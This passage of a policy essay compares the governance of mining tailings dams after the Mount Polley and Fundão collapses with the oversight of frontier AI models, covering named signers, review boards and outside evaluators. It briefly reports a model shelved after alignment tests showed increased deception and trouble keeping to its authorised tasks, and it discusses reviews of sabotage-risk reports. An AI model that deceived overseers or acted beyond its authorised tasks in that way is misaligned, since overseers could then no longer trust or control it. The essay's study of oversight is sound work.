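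The documents suggest that the later firm, AMEC, inherited its predecessor's conclusions without reopening the doubts behind them. AMEC had carried out the mandatory outside review of the dam in 2006, five years before it took over, and that review also did not mention how the foundation would behave in a rapid failure. A handover plan of the kind the Standard requires would have transferred the files, but it would have helped only if somebody had listed the weakest assumptions and the new engineer had retested them.

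A Deviance Accountability Report would also have had mixed results. It would have put the unflattened slope in front of an executive every time, which would have been very useful. But the calculated factors of safety for the embankment that failed were 1.9 at Stage 5, 1.7 at Stage 6 and 1.58 at Stage 9. A running total based on those figures would have shown the dam losing margin but still passing comfortably. It would not have revealed that the design misjudged the ground, because it would only have added up deviations from that design.

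### A vacant post

The last handover within AMEC went worse than the one between firms. Todd Martin, a leading tailings engineer who had served as engineer of record, left for BGC at the end of 2012, and two other senior engineers on the project left around the same time. AMEC had to assemble a new team quickly to keep the client. Stephen Rice, the senior engineer who did so, made Laura Fidel the engineer of record. She had been licensed for a little over two years and had never designed a tailings dam or led a team that did. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Determination of the Discipline Committee* (2021), a ruling by a panel of the province's professional regulator, describes what happened next.

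Fidel understood that AMEC as a firm was the engineer of record and that she was its "point person" with the mine. A construction monitoring manual that she signed in April 2013 named her personally as engineer of record, but no document fully set out what the role involved. AMEC's 2013 budget did not mention the role, and the mine's operating manual described it in two sentences. An expert for the regulator testified that a complex, high-risk dam typically needs an engineer with at least 20 years' experience, but he agreed that British Columbia had no clear or consistent description of the job in 2013. Meanwhile, the mine relied mainly on undergraduate students to monitor the dam and was discussing engineering problems with Martin at BGC without keeping AMEC equally informed.

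Fidel went on leave in February 2014, and AMEC does not appear to have taken any steps to replace her. For the six months between then and the dam's failure, the dam apparently had no individual engineer of record, although AMEC was still the firm of record.

The provincial ministry had relied on the engineer of record throughout. Its staff asked good questions about the foundation and the factor of safety, and the engineer of record answered them. The Independent Expert Engineering Investigation and Review Panel considered the ministry's staff among the best qualified it had met, but concluded that a regulator who is not the designer has to rely on the engineer's expertise. An official who read "engineer of record: AMEC" would reasonably have assumed that a senior person was watching the whole dam, but the engineer who held the title believed that her job was smaller than that.

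### What British Columbia changed

After the breach, the province ordered every tailings facility to have an engineer of record, which had not been a universal requirement, and in 2016 it rewrote the tailings section of its mining code. The Government of British Columbia's *Health, Safety and Reclamation Code for Mines in British Columbia Part 10* (2024), the official guidance to the current version, makes clear that the engineer of record must be a person rather than a company, a point that had confused AMEC. The engineer can coordinate specialists and rely on their work, but must perform certain duties personally.

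Within 72 hours of a new engineer accepting the role, the mine manager must send the chief inspector of mines a written acknowledgement in which the engineer accepts the role and confirms having enough expertise for a dam of that complexity. This requirement would have forced AMEC to discuss the role in 2013. The ministry considers engineers still in post until they give written notice of leaving, and it encourages departing engineers to write to it directly, with their reasons if they wish. A mine that lost three engineers in two years could therefore expect the ministry to ask why.

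Under the code, an engineer who believes that the mine is not fixing a safety deficiency quickly enough notifies the manager in writing. The manager then has 72 hours to report the matter to the chief inspector. If the manager doesn't, the engineer must do so within the next 72 hours. Having no discretion makes the duty easier to carry out, because telling a client "I have to report this" is less hostile than saying "I have decided to report you". When Namba wrote his email, worried about the next day's meeting with Vale, he had no such rule to cite.

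### What the profession did to its members

Engineers and Geoscientists BC brought cases against three of the engineers. It made no allegations about the cause of the collapse, only about whether their work met professional standards. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Mount Polley Investigation Concludes; Three Engineers Disciplined* gives the outcomes:

| Engineer | Main findings or admissions | Penalty |
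|---|---|---|
| Todd Martin | Did not recommend drilling through the crest into the soil under the embankment that later failed; kept no record of important field observations | Fine of 25,000 Canadian dollars and 69,000 in costs |
| Laura Fidel | Too little monitoring; sealed design drawings without sufficient review; left an open excavation at the foot of the dam unassessed | Two-month suspension and three courses |
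| Stephen Rice | Let a junior engineer act as engineer of record; failed in his own role as review engineer | Fine of 25,000 dollars and 107,500 in costs; a two-year suspension if he ever reapplies |

The fines were the maximum the law then allowed. That maximum has since risen to 100,000 dollars for a person and 250,000 dollars for a firm. Martin and Rice had already given up their licences, so the most junior of the three was the only one whose right to practise the regulator interrupted.

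Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Decision and Order of the Discipline Committee on Penalty and Costs* (2022) explains Fidel's suspension. The regulator had asked for four months. Fidel argued for none because senior colleagues had drawn up the budget before she took over, and it allowed for only one site visit, which she made. The discipline panel accepted that nothing she did was linked to the breach and that AMEC should never have put her in that position. It still suspended her, seven and a half years after the collapse, because unprofessional work on a large dam can put lives at risk and the public needs to see the profession take it seriously.

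The regulator lost on its most important charge, that she was unqualified and should have refused the role. Two of the three discipline panel members found no breach. The third thought she had breached the profession's code of ethics, but agreed that this did not amount to unprofessional conduct. The lack of a job description was a major factor in the decision, and without one it is difficult to discipline someone for falling short of the role.

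AMEC itself faced no proceedings of this kind, although the 2021 ruling blames its management for the appointment. The regulator has since gained the power to oversee engineering firms as well as individuals. That change seems right, because the firm decided the staffing and budget.

### Would a named person make an AI sign-off believable?

The case for naming someone rests on four premises: the signer can be identified, understands the whole system, can stop the work, and belongs to a profession that has standards and can punish members who ignore them. If all four hold, outsiders can infer from a signature that a competent person with something to lose has reviewed the whole system and chosen not to object. The Mount Polley failure casts doubt on each premise, even for dams, and frontier models raise further problems.

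A developer could meet the first premise simply by publishing a name, and some have gone part of the way. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 made a "Responsible Scaling Officer" responsible for approving the relevant training and release decisions, and the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. The role is closer to mining's accountable executive than to its engineer of record, because someone so senior has many other duties and cannot examine each model in depth. A large developer probably needs both roles. AMEC's example also shows that publishing a name can do harm if outsiders rely on it and the role has little substance. A developer that names a signer should therefore publish the signer's written acceptance, describe the signer's authority, and say how much time and staff it has set aside for the role.

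Understanding the whole system is much harder for a frontier model than for a dam. One experienced engineer can reasonably hope to know a dam's ground, materials, water and history. Martin had that kind of experience, and the weak layer still went unnoticed while he was responsible for the dam. Separate teams choose a frontier model's training data, run the training, shape the model's behaviour afterwards, build the filters and connect the model to outside tools. AI systems write much of the code. No one person has read it all, and reading it would not reveal what the trained model will do.

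For large dams, British Columbia lets the engineer of record coordinate specialists. An AI developer could do the same. The head of each team would sign a statement about one part, and the signer for the whole model would answer for the gaps between the parts, where a problem is most likely to be nobody's responsibility. For example, the filter team may have assumed that the model cannot browse the web, while the product team is about to let it. The final signature would then mean "I have checked that these statements fit together and cover everything", which the signer could say more honestly than the broader claim "I understand this model".

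The Deviance Accountability Report would be easier to apply to AI models than any other part of the role. Developers keep changing a model after they have tested it. Suppose that at launch a model's filters miss 1 in 100 dangerous requests. Over the following months, staff loosen a filter that annoys biologists, allow longer conversations, add a tool and retrain the model slightly. Each change adds half a percentage point to the miss rate, which looks negligible. Together, the four changes triple the rate, from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. A signer who had to report the running total would notice. As at Mount Polley, the report would be no better than its baseline. If the original tests had missed a dangerous ability, the running total would not reflect it.

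### An in-house refusal

The third premise, that the signer can stop the work, does not always hold in mining. No requirement in the Standard gives the engineer of record the power to halt construction. The written agreement may grant that power. If it doesn't, the engineer can only advise, refuse to sign, resign or, in British Columbia, go to the chief inspector.

OpenAI stopped one of its own releases in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. According to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a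 later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The case is evidence that in-house safety staff do not always approve a product their employer wants to sell. A delay so close to a planned launch is expensive, and a named person publicly gave the reason. Because OpenAI's reviewers evidently sometimes refuse, their approvals are also somewhat more informative. The Standard accepts in-house engineers of record, so working inside the company does not by itself disqualify Jain's judgement.

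But the public account does not show who had the power to stop the release. Jain may have had a veto, or may have given advice that the chief executive happened to accept. Outsiders can tell the difference only when safety staff say no and management wants to go ahead. British Columbia's reporting duty is designed for that disagreement. An equivalent for AI would require the signer to tell a public authority within days if the developer was going to release a model over a written objection. One refusal also does not show how many other models should have failed. Outsiders would need to know the criterion, the results for GPT-6.1 Astra and what had changed by the time GPT-6.2 Astra passed.

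### Signing without a profession

The fourth premise is currently false for AI. Evaluators don't need a licence to declare a model safe, so they can't lose one for doing it carelessly. An evaluator who signs for a dangerous model may lose their reputation or job, and may face legal liability, but can still sign for other models.

Licensing proposals for AI have mostly concerned companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Under that scheme, the person who signs off on a model's safety would still have no licence to lose. Individual licensing has been tried in software engineering, with little success. NCEES, the body that writes the American engineering licence exams, introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in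 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it. Few employers or laws required the licence, so few people wanted it. A licence for AI safety signers would probably fail for the same reason unless some rule required their signature before a model's release.

The Mount Polley rulings suggest that a written account of the signer's duties should come before a licence. British Columbia had a licensed profession, a code of ethics and a regulator willing to spend years on three cases. It had no written account of what an engineer of record had to do, and the regulator's most important charge failed largely for that reason. AI developers could write the equivalent for their signers now, without waiting for a profession to form. It would state what the signer must examine, which changes require a new signature, how much experience the job requires, and when the signer must refuse to sign. If several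 developers adopted the same text, a later regulator would have a standard for judging signers.

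## Independent review boards, and the one that did not prevent a collapse

The mining reforms bring in outside experts to question an engineer of record's assumptions, such as the mistaken view of the clay that one firm passed to the next at Mount Polley. Samarco, which operated the Fundão dam in Brazil, had a board of such experts from 2009. For almost two years the board warned of poor drainage on the side of the dam that gave way in November 2015, killing 19 people.

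### Three kinds of outside review

The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* provides for a standing board, a single senior reviewer and a periodic dam safety review:

| | Independent review board | Senior independent reviewer | Dam safety review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dams | Very High and Extreme, the top two grades for the harm a failure would do | All others, if the operator appoints one | All |
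| Who | A panel whose expertise matches the dam's problems | One person with at least 15 years' experience in the subject | A contractor, who may not do two in a row |
| How often | "At appropriate intervals" throughout the dam's life | The same | Every 5 years for Very High and Extreme dams, every 10 for the rest |
| What they see | Everything from the choice of site to monitoring and risk management | The same | The dam's engineering, operation and governance at one point in time |
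| Reports to | The accountable executive | The accountable executive | Not specified |
| What the operator must publish | Nothing | Nothing | A summary of material findings and of what it did about them |

Board members and senior reviewers must never have been directly involved in the design or operation of the dam they review. The operator has to send them its risk assessments and the design basis report. They also review any decision to leave an old dam below the current design criteria. Under the Standard, operators of lower-grade dams "may" appoint a senior reviewer, but in practice they need one, because somebody independent has to review every design basis report.

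Operators do not have to obey any of these reviewers until the end of a dam's life, when the dam counts as safely closed only if a board or senior reviewer confirms it. Before then, the operator can reject a board's advice without writing down why. The board also has no right to address the company's directors, which is strange because, under the Standard, they receive the results of routine reviews of the company's management systems.

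The rule against consecutive dam safety reviews by the same contractor brings in a reviewer who can fail the dam without admitting a mistake in passing it five years earlier. Each new contractor has to learn the dam from its files, but a standing board makes up for this because the Standard sets no limit on how long its members may serve. The rule still allows two firms to take turns for as long as the dam stands. It also allows a firm to review a dam and later become its engineer of record, as AMEC did at Mount Polley.

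### Montana's panel can hold up a permit

The US state of Montana made outside review a legal requirement for new and expanded tailings dams in 2015. The current law, the Montana Code Annotated's *Independent review panel* (2025), has the operator propose at least three experts, most of them licensed engineers. The state's Department of Environmental Quality can reject any of them. The operator pays the panel, but no member may be an employee of the operator, the designer, the engineer of record or the builder. The review then goes as follows:

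1. The panel studies the design and anything else it asks for. Every member signs a report, which goes to the department as well as to the operator.
2. If the report recommends changes, the engineer of record must make them and send the design back to the panel.
3. The engineer certifies the design only after the panel agrees in writing that the changes are adequate. The law calls the panel's determination "conclusive".
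4. The department issues a draft permit once it has the certified design, the panel's report and an operating manual.

A panel can therefore hold up a permit by withholding its written agreement. This power comes from the Montana Legislature's *HB 699* (2025), which added the panel's second review of the design. Before that, the engineer of record changed and certified the design without going back to the panel, and so decided whether the panel's concerns had been met. The power also depends on the department objecting in time (within 90 days for a first application), because the law otherwise treats the application as complete.

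The panel's work continues after the permit. It meets at least once a year during initial construction and at least every five years while the mine is adding tailings. It inspects the dam, interviews staff and can read any record it needs. If it finds an imminent threat to people or the environment, it must tell the department immediately. The operator has 60 days to answer each report with a plan for carrying out the recommendations, and the panel must approve the plan. An operator that then fails to follow the plan faces state enforcement.

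The Yankee Doodle dam at Butte has had a review panel since 2015 (Independent Review Panel, *2025 IRP Periodic Review*, 2025). The panel reviewed one raise in 2017 and the next in May 2025, when it assessed a plan to take the crest to 6,560 feet above sea level (Robertson, Smith and van Zyl, *Report of the Independent Review Panel*, 2025). The law requires operators to make a reasonable effort to keep the same panel members from one raise to the next. Operators whose mines disturb only a small area are exempt from the panel requirement, according to *Global Benchmarking of Mining Waste Rules* (2025) by the American campaign group Earthworks.

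### How Fundão went wrong

In November 2025 the High Court in London found BHP, which owned half of Samarco, liable for the collapse, in a case brought by more than 600,000 Brazilian people, businesses and public bodies. The judgment, *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Limited & Anor* (2025), describes in unusual detail how a company treated its review board.

Samarco's iron ore left two kinds of tailings: sands, which drain freely, and slimes, which are fine and weak and hold water. The dam's designer, Pimenta de Ávila, planned to keep the sands at the front dry with large drains underneath, so that they could hold back the slimes behind them. A beach of sand 200 metres wide was to keep the slimes away from the crest.

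Samarco gradually lost each of these protections. In April 2009 water broke out of the slope because a contractor had built the base drains badly and never finished part of them. Samarco sealed the drains and laid a new one higher up, which left the sand below it wet. As the dam rose, it also spread up the sides of the valley, beyond the edges of the new drain. The concrete tunnels that carried surface water away under the dam then turned out to be defective too. By October 2012 the tunnel on the left side could not bear any more weight, so Samarco moved the crest on that side back, eventually by 150 metres, to above an area where slimes had settled. Nobody designed this change, which became known as the Setback, beyond a preliminary sketch.

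The panel that investigated the collapse (Morgenstern and colleagues, 2016) found that each raise then pressed harder on the slimes, which spread sideways. The loose, wet sand above them lost its sideways support and liquefied. Three small earthquakes that afternoon probably only hastened a failure that was already well advanced. Samarco and its two owners had commissioned the panel, but neither side in the London case challenged its main findings.

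### What the review board told Samarco

Samarco set up its review board after the drains failed in 2009. The board reported directly to Samarco's directors, and BHP staff received many of its reports.

| Date | What the board reported or asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | Samarco's records of how the dam differed from its design were too poor for the board to make its planned assessment | In 2013 BHP's auditors were still recommending accurate records |
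| October 2012 | The board had seen no design for the Setback, and asked for one | It never received one |
| January 2014 | The drain was not controlling water on the left side; Samarco should add drains and fill in the Setback as soon as possible | Work on another drain there began in November 2014 |
| July 2014 | Water pressure was rising at both sides; Samarco should add drains and gauges | The left side cracked on 27 August; gauges went in on the Setback in September |
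| November 2014 | Samarco should fill in the Setback as a priority and, until then, keep it below 20 metres high with a 200-metre beach | Samarco's own slides that month showed a beach of 130 metres; the Setback was still there when the dam failed |

The board was therefore right about the drainage and where the danger lay, and right to ask for the missing design. The court found that a proper design and an independent review of it would have exposed how unstable the left side was.

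### Why the dam kept rising

Samarco raised the crest on the left side by about 25 metres between December 2013 and the collapse because it needed the space. In 2011 its directors had approved a plan to raise iron ore pellet production by nearly 39 per cent, and from March 2014 the expanded plant sent much more waste to the dam.

The board's two main requests were also hard to carry out together, because Samarco had to leave the Setback open to build more drains on the left side and so could not fill it in quickly. It could have stopped raising the dam until both jobs were finished. BHP argued in court that none of the experts' reports had recommended stopping. The board's recommendations quoted in the judgment do set conditions for continuing, such as a maximum height and a minimum beach. BHP's own engineering expert accepted that a reader could infer from the November 2014 report that the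 board was worried about further raising. But a company with a production target can easily miss a worry it has to infer, and an explicit recommendation to stop would have been much harder to ignore.

A stability calculation would have given it grounds to do so. Samarco's register of possible failures listed a liquefaction study as a task in 2012, but the study was still in its "initial phase" in July 2015. Antonio Gens, the claimants' engineering expert, later did the calculation from data that Samarco had or could easily have obtained. He put the undrained factor of safety on the left side at 1.02 in August 2014, when the slope cracked. A supporting berm raised it to 1.36 the next month, but it fell to 1.24 by August 2015 and 1.20 by November as the dam rose. The designer had asked for more than 1.5. BHP offered no calculation of its own, and the judge thought it "inconceivable" that anyone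 would have kept raising the dam after seeing such figures.

Meanwhile the board was getting weaker, and people at BHP knew it. In May 2013 Andrew Robertson, a board member (and a different engineer from the Robertson who led the Brumadinho inquiry), described its problems in an email that reached BHP's auditors. He had originally proposed the board, but wrote that Samarco had "poorly used" it. Samarco had recently been changing meeting dates at short notice, and he and the chair had both missed the latest meeting. He also thought Samarco was running its dams beyond reasonable limits.

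One auditor suggested a formal finding that the board was ineffective, since BHP and Vale were relying on it as a critical control. His colleagues decided against it, partly because the board only gave advice, but the audit recommended that Samarco record its reasons whenever it rejected that advice. In June 2015 a BHP manager wrote that the board was no longer effective, because only one member had come to its latest inspection. Two months later a BHP auditor described the board's role as "of the utmost importance" and concluded that Samarco had the risk of a dam failure well under control.

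BHP's risk system listed the review board as one of six safeguards against a collapse and rated all six as adequate. BHP therefore counted the board's existence as evidence that the dam was safe, even while the board's reports described serious problems with the dam.

The court heard seven witnesses from BHP but no member of the review board, so its account of the board comes mostly from reports and emails. Fundão is also a single case, and a board that persuades an operator not to build a dangerous raise does not end up in court. The case therefore shows in some detail how one board failed, but it can't be used to estimate how often boards work.

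In January 2026 the trial judge refused BHP permission to appeal on everything except interest on legal costs. BHP then applied to the Court of Appeal, arguing that the judge had failed to engage with its case on liability and time limits. The court gave the reasons for its decision on that application in *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor* (2026), stressing that appeal courts very rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, especially findings that rest on expert evidence. It expects a second trial, on damages and other remaining issues, to run from late 2027 into 2028.

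### What a board needs

Fundão suggests five conditions for a useful board. Neither Samarco's board nor the Standard meets all of them, and Montana comes closest:

| Condition | Samarco's board | The Standard | Montana's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Never received the Setback's design | The operator must send certain documents | The operator must provide what the panel asks for |
| Continuity | Members missed meetings; one attended in mid-2015 | Review throughout the dam's life, with no rule on attendance | The operator must try to keep the same members |
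| An answer to its advice | BHP's auditors recommended written reasons | Not required | A plan within 60 days, which the panel must approve |
| A route past the executive | To Samarco's directors | None | To a state department |
| Publication | Reports circulated inside Samarco and BHP | Not required | Reports go to a public agency |

A duty to answer would probably have done the most for the least money. Samarco would have had to reply to each recommendation within a month, saying that it had done the work, would do it by a certain date, or refused for a stated reason. By November 2014 its directors would have had a list that included "Design for the Setback: requested 25 months ago, not supplied". Some might still have ignored it, but they could not have said later that nobody had told them about it.

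Samarco's review board could bypass the executives and report to the directors, but the directors had approved the expansion. BHP also received the warnings, and it shared in the profits. A review board with bad news needs access to someone who does not gain from production, which in practice means a public authority.

Publication would have involved the people most at risk. The village of Bento Rodrigues lay just downstream, and according to BHP's 2014 records, the villagers had taken no part in the emergency planning. Experts may write more cautiously if they know lawyers and journalists will read their reports, which is a fair argument against publishing everything. The operator could publish the recommendations and its responses and keep the discussion private.

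Even Montana's law might not have required a prompt review of the Setback. The state requires a new design review for an "expansion", meaning a change that could take the dam's storage above what its permit allows. The Setback moved the crest back and added no storage, so the panel might have learned of it only at the next five-yearly review, unless the engineer of record or the department raised it first. An AI rule that required outside review only for a "new model" would have the same gap, since developers keep changing released models. Any change that could affect safety should trigger a review, whatever the company calls it.

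### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is probably the closest thing AI has to a standing review board at a single company. It has assessed the AI developer Anthropic's safety claims several times. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the argument that the company's models were very unlikely to sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR (2026) published a further review of a sabotage report in March. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the automation of AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the risk.

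In November 2026 METR published two more documents on how far AI is speeding up the development of better AI. Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves less time to test each model. METR had unusually good access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held some fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

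Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Samarco's board had no such right. When the design for the Setback did not arrive, the board could note this in its next report, but nobody outside the companies would read it. Mining review boards could benefit from terms like METR's.

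The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what private access can add. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low but, unlike the company, found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. People who read only the public version could not have known how close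 the figure was to two, just as people who heard that the Brumadinho dam was "stable" did not know that its factor of safety was 1.09.

METR did better than Samarco's board on information and publication, but its position is weaker in other ways. A mining board's remit runs from the choice of site to closure, while each of METR's reviews has dealt with one report or one question. Publishing a disagreement puts some pressure on a company to respond, but Montana requires the operator to write a plan and get the reviewers' approval. METR disagreed about a threshold but agreed that the risk was low, so it is still unknown how these arrangements would work if METR thought a model too dangerous to release and Anthropic wanted to release it.

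Redaction is also a harder problem for AI than for dams. An operator that publishes its water-pressure readings does not make anyone else's dam less safe. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable if rapid progress is itself a danger, but it is also commercially convenient, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. Montana's arrangement suggests that the reviewer could send the complete report to a public authority bound to keep it confidential, and publish only the redacted version. Officials could then at least judge whether the redactions were fair and whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusion.

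### Government institutes

A government institute that tests models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, is part of the state, so its staff can tell ministers about a danger without needing a special right to do so. Samarco's board lacked that route. Like that board, though, the institute depends on the company it reviews for access, and the company decides what to do about the findings. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an institute sees as much as METR saw at Anthropic.

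A law like Montana's would change this by making the developer wait until the institute, or a panel it had approved, agreed in writing that the developer had fixed the problems it found. The main difficulty would be time. METR spent eleven weeks on essentially one question, which a developer would consider a very long delay for a finished model, so reviewers would have to start while the model was still in training. The Standard similarly requires a dam's operator to appoint the board early in a project, when changing the design is still cheap.

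## Classifying by consequence: stricter rules where failure would do more harm

Under the Standard, the operator assigns each dam to one of five classes by estimating how much harm its failure would do, however unlikely that failure is. Dams in higher classes must be designed for bigger floods and reviewed more often by outsiders, and they require more work from the accountable executive. Only dams in the top two classes must have a standing review board.

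### From a breach map to a class

The operator starts with a breach analysis, a study that assumes the dam has failed and estimates where the tailings would go. It then compares the result with a table in the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management*, which ICOLD developed, according to the Global Tailings Review's *Questions Posed During the Launch of the Global Industry Standard* (2020):

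| Class | People at risk | Expected deaths | Economic loss | Time to restore the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | None | Under $1 million | Minimal, short-term damage |
| Significant | 1–10 | Unspecified | Under $10 million | 1 to 5 years |
| High | 10–100 | 1–10 possible | Under $100 million | More than 5 years |
| Very High | 100–1,000 | 10–100 likely | Under $1 billion | 5 to 20 years |
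| Extreme | Over 1,000 | Over 100 | Over $1 billion | Over 20 years, or impossible |

A further category covers health, livelihoods and heritage. For example, a failure that disrupted work or services for 5,000 people for years would be rated Extreme.

A dam's class depends on its most severe category of harm. Averaging the categories would let low environmental damage offset expected deaths. Suppose eight people live below a dam and the operator estimates that a failure would kill four of them. The number of people at risk would make the dam Significant, but the expected deaths make it High. If the spill would also ruin a river for thirty years, the dam is Extreme, even though only eight people live below it.

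### What the class triggers

A design flood is the largest flood that a dam must be able to withstand. Engineers describe it by the chance that a bigger one arrives in any given year. The Standard uses the same odds for earthquakes:

| Class | Design flood and earthquake | Chance of a bigger flood within 20 years | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 200 a year | 9.5% | Safety review every 10 years |
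| Significant | 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | Safety review every 10 years |
| High | 1 in 2,475 | 0.8% | Safety review every 10 years |
| Very High | 1 in 5,000 | 0.4% | Standing board; safety review every 5 years |
| Extreme | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Standing board; safety review every 5 years |

The third column comes from a short formula. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of at least one bigger flood in n years is

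1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a Low dam, p is 0.005, so the chance of getting through one year without a flood bigger than the dam was designed for is 0.995. The chance of getting through twenty years is 0.995²⁰, or about 0.905, which leaves a chance of about 9.5 per cent that at least one bigger flood will occur. Such a flood won't necessarily destroy the dam, but the design doesn't guarantee that the dam will survive it.

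After permanent closure, the 1-in-10,000 criterion applies to every class of dam, because a closed dam has to stand indefinitely. Over a thousand years, a dam built for the 1-in-10,000 flood has a 9.5 per cent chance of facing a larger one. A Low dam, built to the 1-in-200 criterion, has the same chance of exceeding its design flood over twenty years, and a chance of more than 99 per cent over a thousand.

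In September 2020, Amanda Adams, a tailings engineer at the consultancy Stantec, compared these criteria with the Canadian Dam Association's guidance. She found them stricter for Low and Significant dams and similar for High ones. Many owners of existing dams in the top two classes had designed for a "probable maximum" storm, which engineers derive from weather physics rather than a yearly chance. They now had to check whether that storm was at least as big as the 1-in-10,000 storm.

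If a dam is classed High or above, senior reviewers must also examine the company's management systems for it at least every three years. For these dams, the accountable executive must confirm at least every five years that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing it further would cost far more than the benefit could justify. The executive must also look for ways to reduce the harm a failure would cause downstream. The Standard normally excludes structures that are no more than 2.5 metres high and hold no more than 30,000 cubic metres, but it covers structures of any size if they are classed High or above.

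### Why the class leaves out probability

According to the Standard's glossary, a breach analysis uses scenarios "not connected to probability of occurrence". Risk normally means probability combined with harm. The best reason to leave out probability here is that the reviewers are there to check it. If an operator could avoid a review board by showing that its dam was very unlikely to fail, the dams whose operators were most overconfident would get the least review. Harm is also easier to estimate, because engineers can count the houses on a flood map but can disagree for years about the strength of tailings.

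To test the choice, take three invented dams:

| Dam | Chance of failure per year | Deaths if it fails | Class | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: well built, above a town | 1 in 100,000 | 500 | Extreme | 0.005 |
| B: poorly built, above empty land | 1 in 100 | 0 | Significant | 0 |
| C: poorly built, above a hamlet | 1 in 100 | 4 | High | 0.04 |

Classifying by consequence rightly puts reviewers at dam A rather than dam B. Suppose the designers of dam A missed a weak layer, as happened at Mount Polley, and the true chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 a year. Expected deaths would be 0.5 a year, not 0.005, while a similar mistake at dam B would kill nobody.

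The lighter rules for Dam C are harder to defend. It has eight times the expected deaths of A, yet its operator needs no board and only one safety review every ten years. The operator may also design it for a smaller flood, although the Standard's preamble refers to "zero tolerance for human fatality". A company that used the classes to decide which dam to repair first would wrongly start with A.

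The Standard partly addresses this by requiring a separate risk assessment at least every three years and urgent action on any unacceptable risk. That assessment does include probability, so it should put C at the top of the repair list. The class is therefore a reasonable way to allocate reviewers, as long as nobody treats a low class as evidence that a dam is safe.

### How the failed dams had been classed

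Brazil gave each mining dam two ratings, one for the damage a failure could do and one for the risk of failure. The mining regulator rated both the Fundão and Brumadinho dams high in potential damage and low in risk before they collapsed. The damage ratings were right, since the deaths alone would make Fundão at least Very High under the Standard and Brumadinho Extreme. But the risk ratings, which rested largely on information from the operators, were badly wrong. This supports leaving probability out of the classification, because a rule that combined the two ratings would have relaxed the requirements for both dams.

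Mount Polley is a less favourable case for the Standard. Its engineers had classed the dam as Significant under the Canadian Dam Association's scheme, which uses the same five class names as the Standard. Nobody died, so the low class was reasonable as a prediction of deaths, but the spill did serious environmental damage. A collapse like Mount Polley's, one of the three that led to the reforms, could therefore happen again at a dam whose correct class doesn't require a review board.

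A more basic engineering objection is that, according to the Standard's glossary, the class informs the "external loading" part of the design, meaning floods and earthquakes. All three dams failed through weaknesses in their own materials or foundations, not because a flood or earthquake exceeded the design, so designing for a larger flood would not have saved any of them. The Standard sets no minimum factor of safety for any class. It leaves designers to choose one, with instructions to consider the materials and the quality of management and to be conservative about brittle failures.

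A dam's consequence class helps with these internal weaknesses mainly by bringing in more reviewers. The Global Tailings Review reports that Norbert Morgenstern, who led the Fundão investigation, favours basing decisions on the safety of each dam, with better monitoring and modelling. Two dams classed as Extreme may share a design flood but have entirely different weak points, so the design work has to start from the individual dam rather than its class.

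### Building for people who have not arrived yet

A dam's class can rise without any change to the dam if people settle below it decades after it is built. The Standard therefore requires the operator of a new dam to prepare preliminary designs for its current class and for higher ones, including Extreme. The operator can then either build to the Extreme criteria from the start, or build to the current criteria and show that an upgrade to Extreme will remain feasible throughout the dam's life. The accountable executive must personally make and record the decision to take the second option. Stantec's Adams describes the rule as protection for communities that may later develop near a mine.

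To keep a dam upgradable, a mine might leave room for a wider spillway and keep the ground at the foot of the dam free for a supporting berm. If the mine builds a processing plant there, it will have no room to add the berm later.

The operator must review the class at each dam safety review and at least every five years, or sooner after a material change, and then has three years to complete an upgrade. If families settle below a Low dam just after a review and nobody at the mine notices, they could live there for eight years before the upgrade is finished. In that time, the chance of a flood bigger than the dam's design is about 4 per cent, against less than 0.1 per cent at an Extreme dam. The operator needs to show only "at a proof of concept level" that an upgrade is feasible, and the Standard doesn't require it to set money aside for one.

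If the engineer of record decides that upgrading an existing dam is not viable, and an independent reviewer has examined that decision, the executive can instead approve measures that reduce the probability and the harm of a failure. Some exemption was unavoidable because thousands of existing dams had no room for a larger spillway, but it applies to the old dams that most need upgrading.

### Arguing a class down

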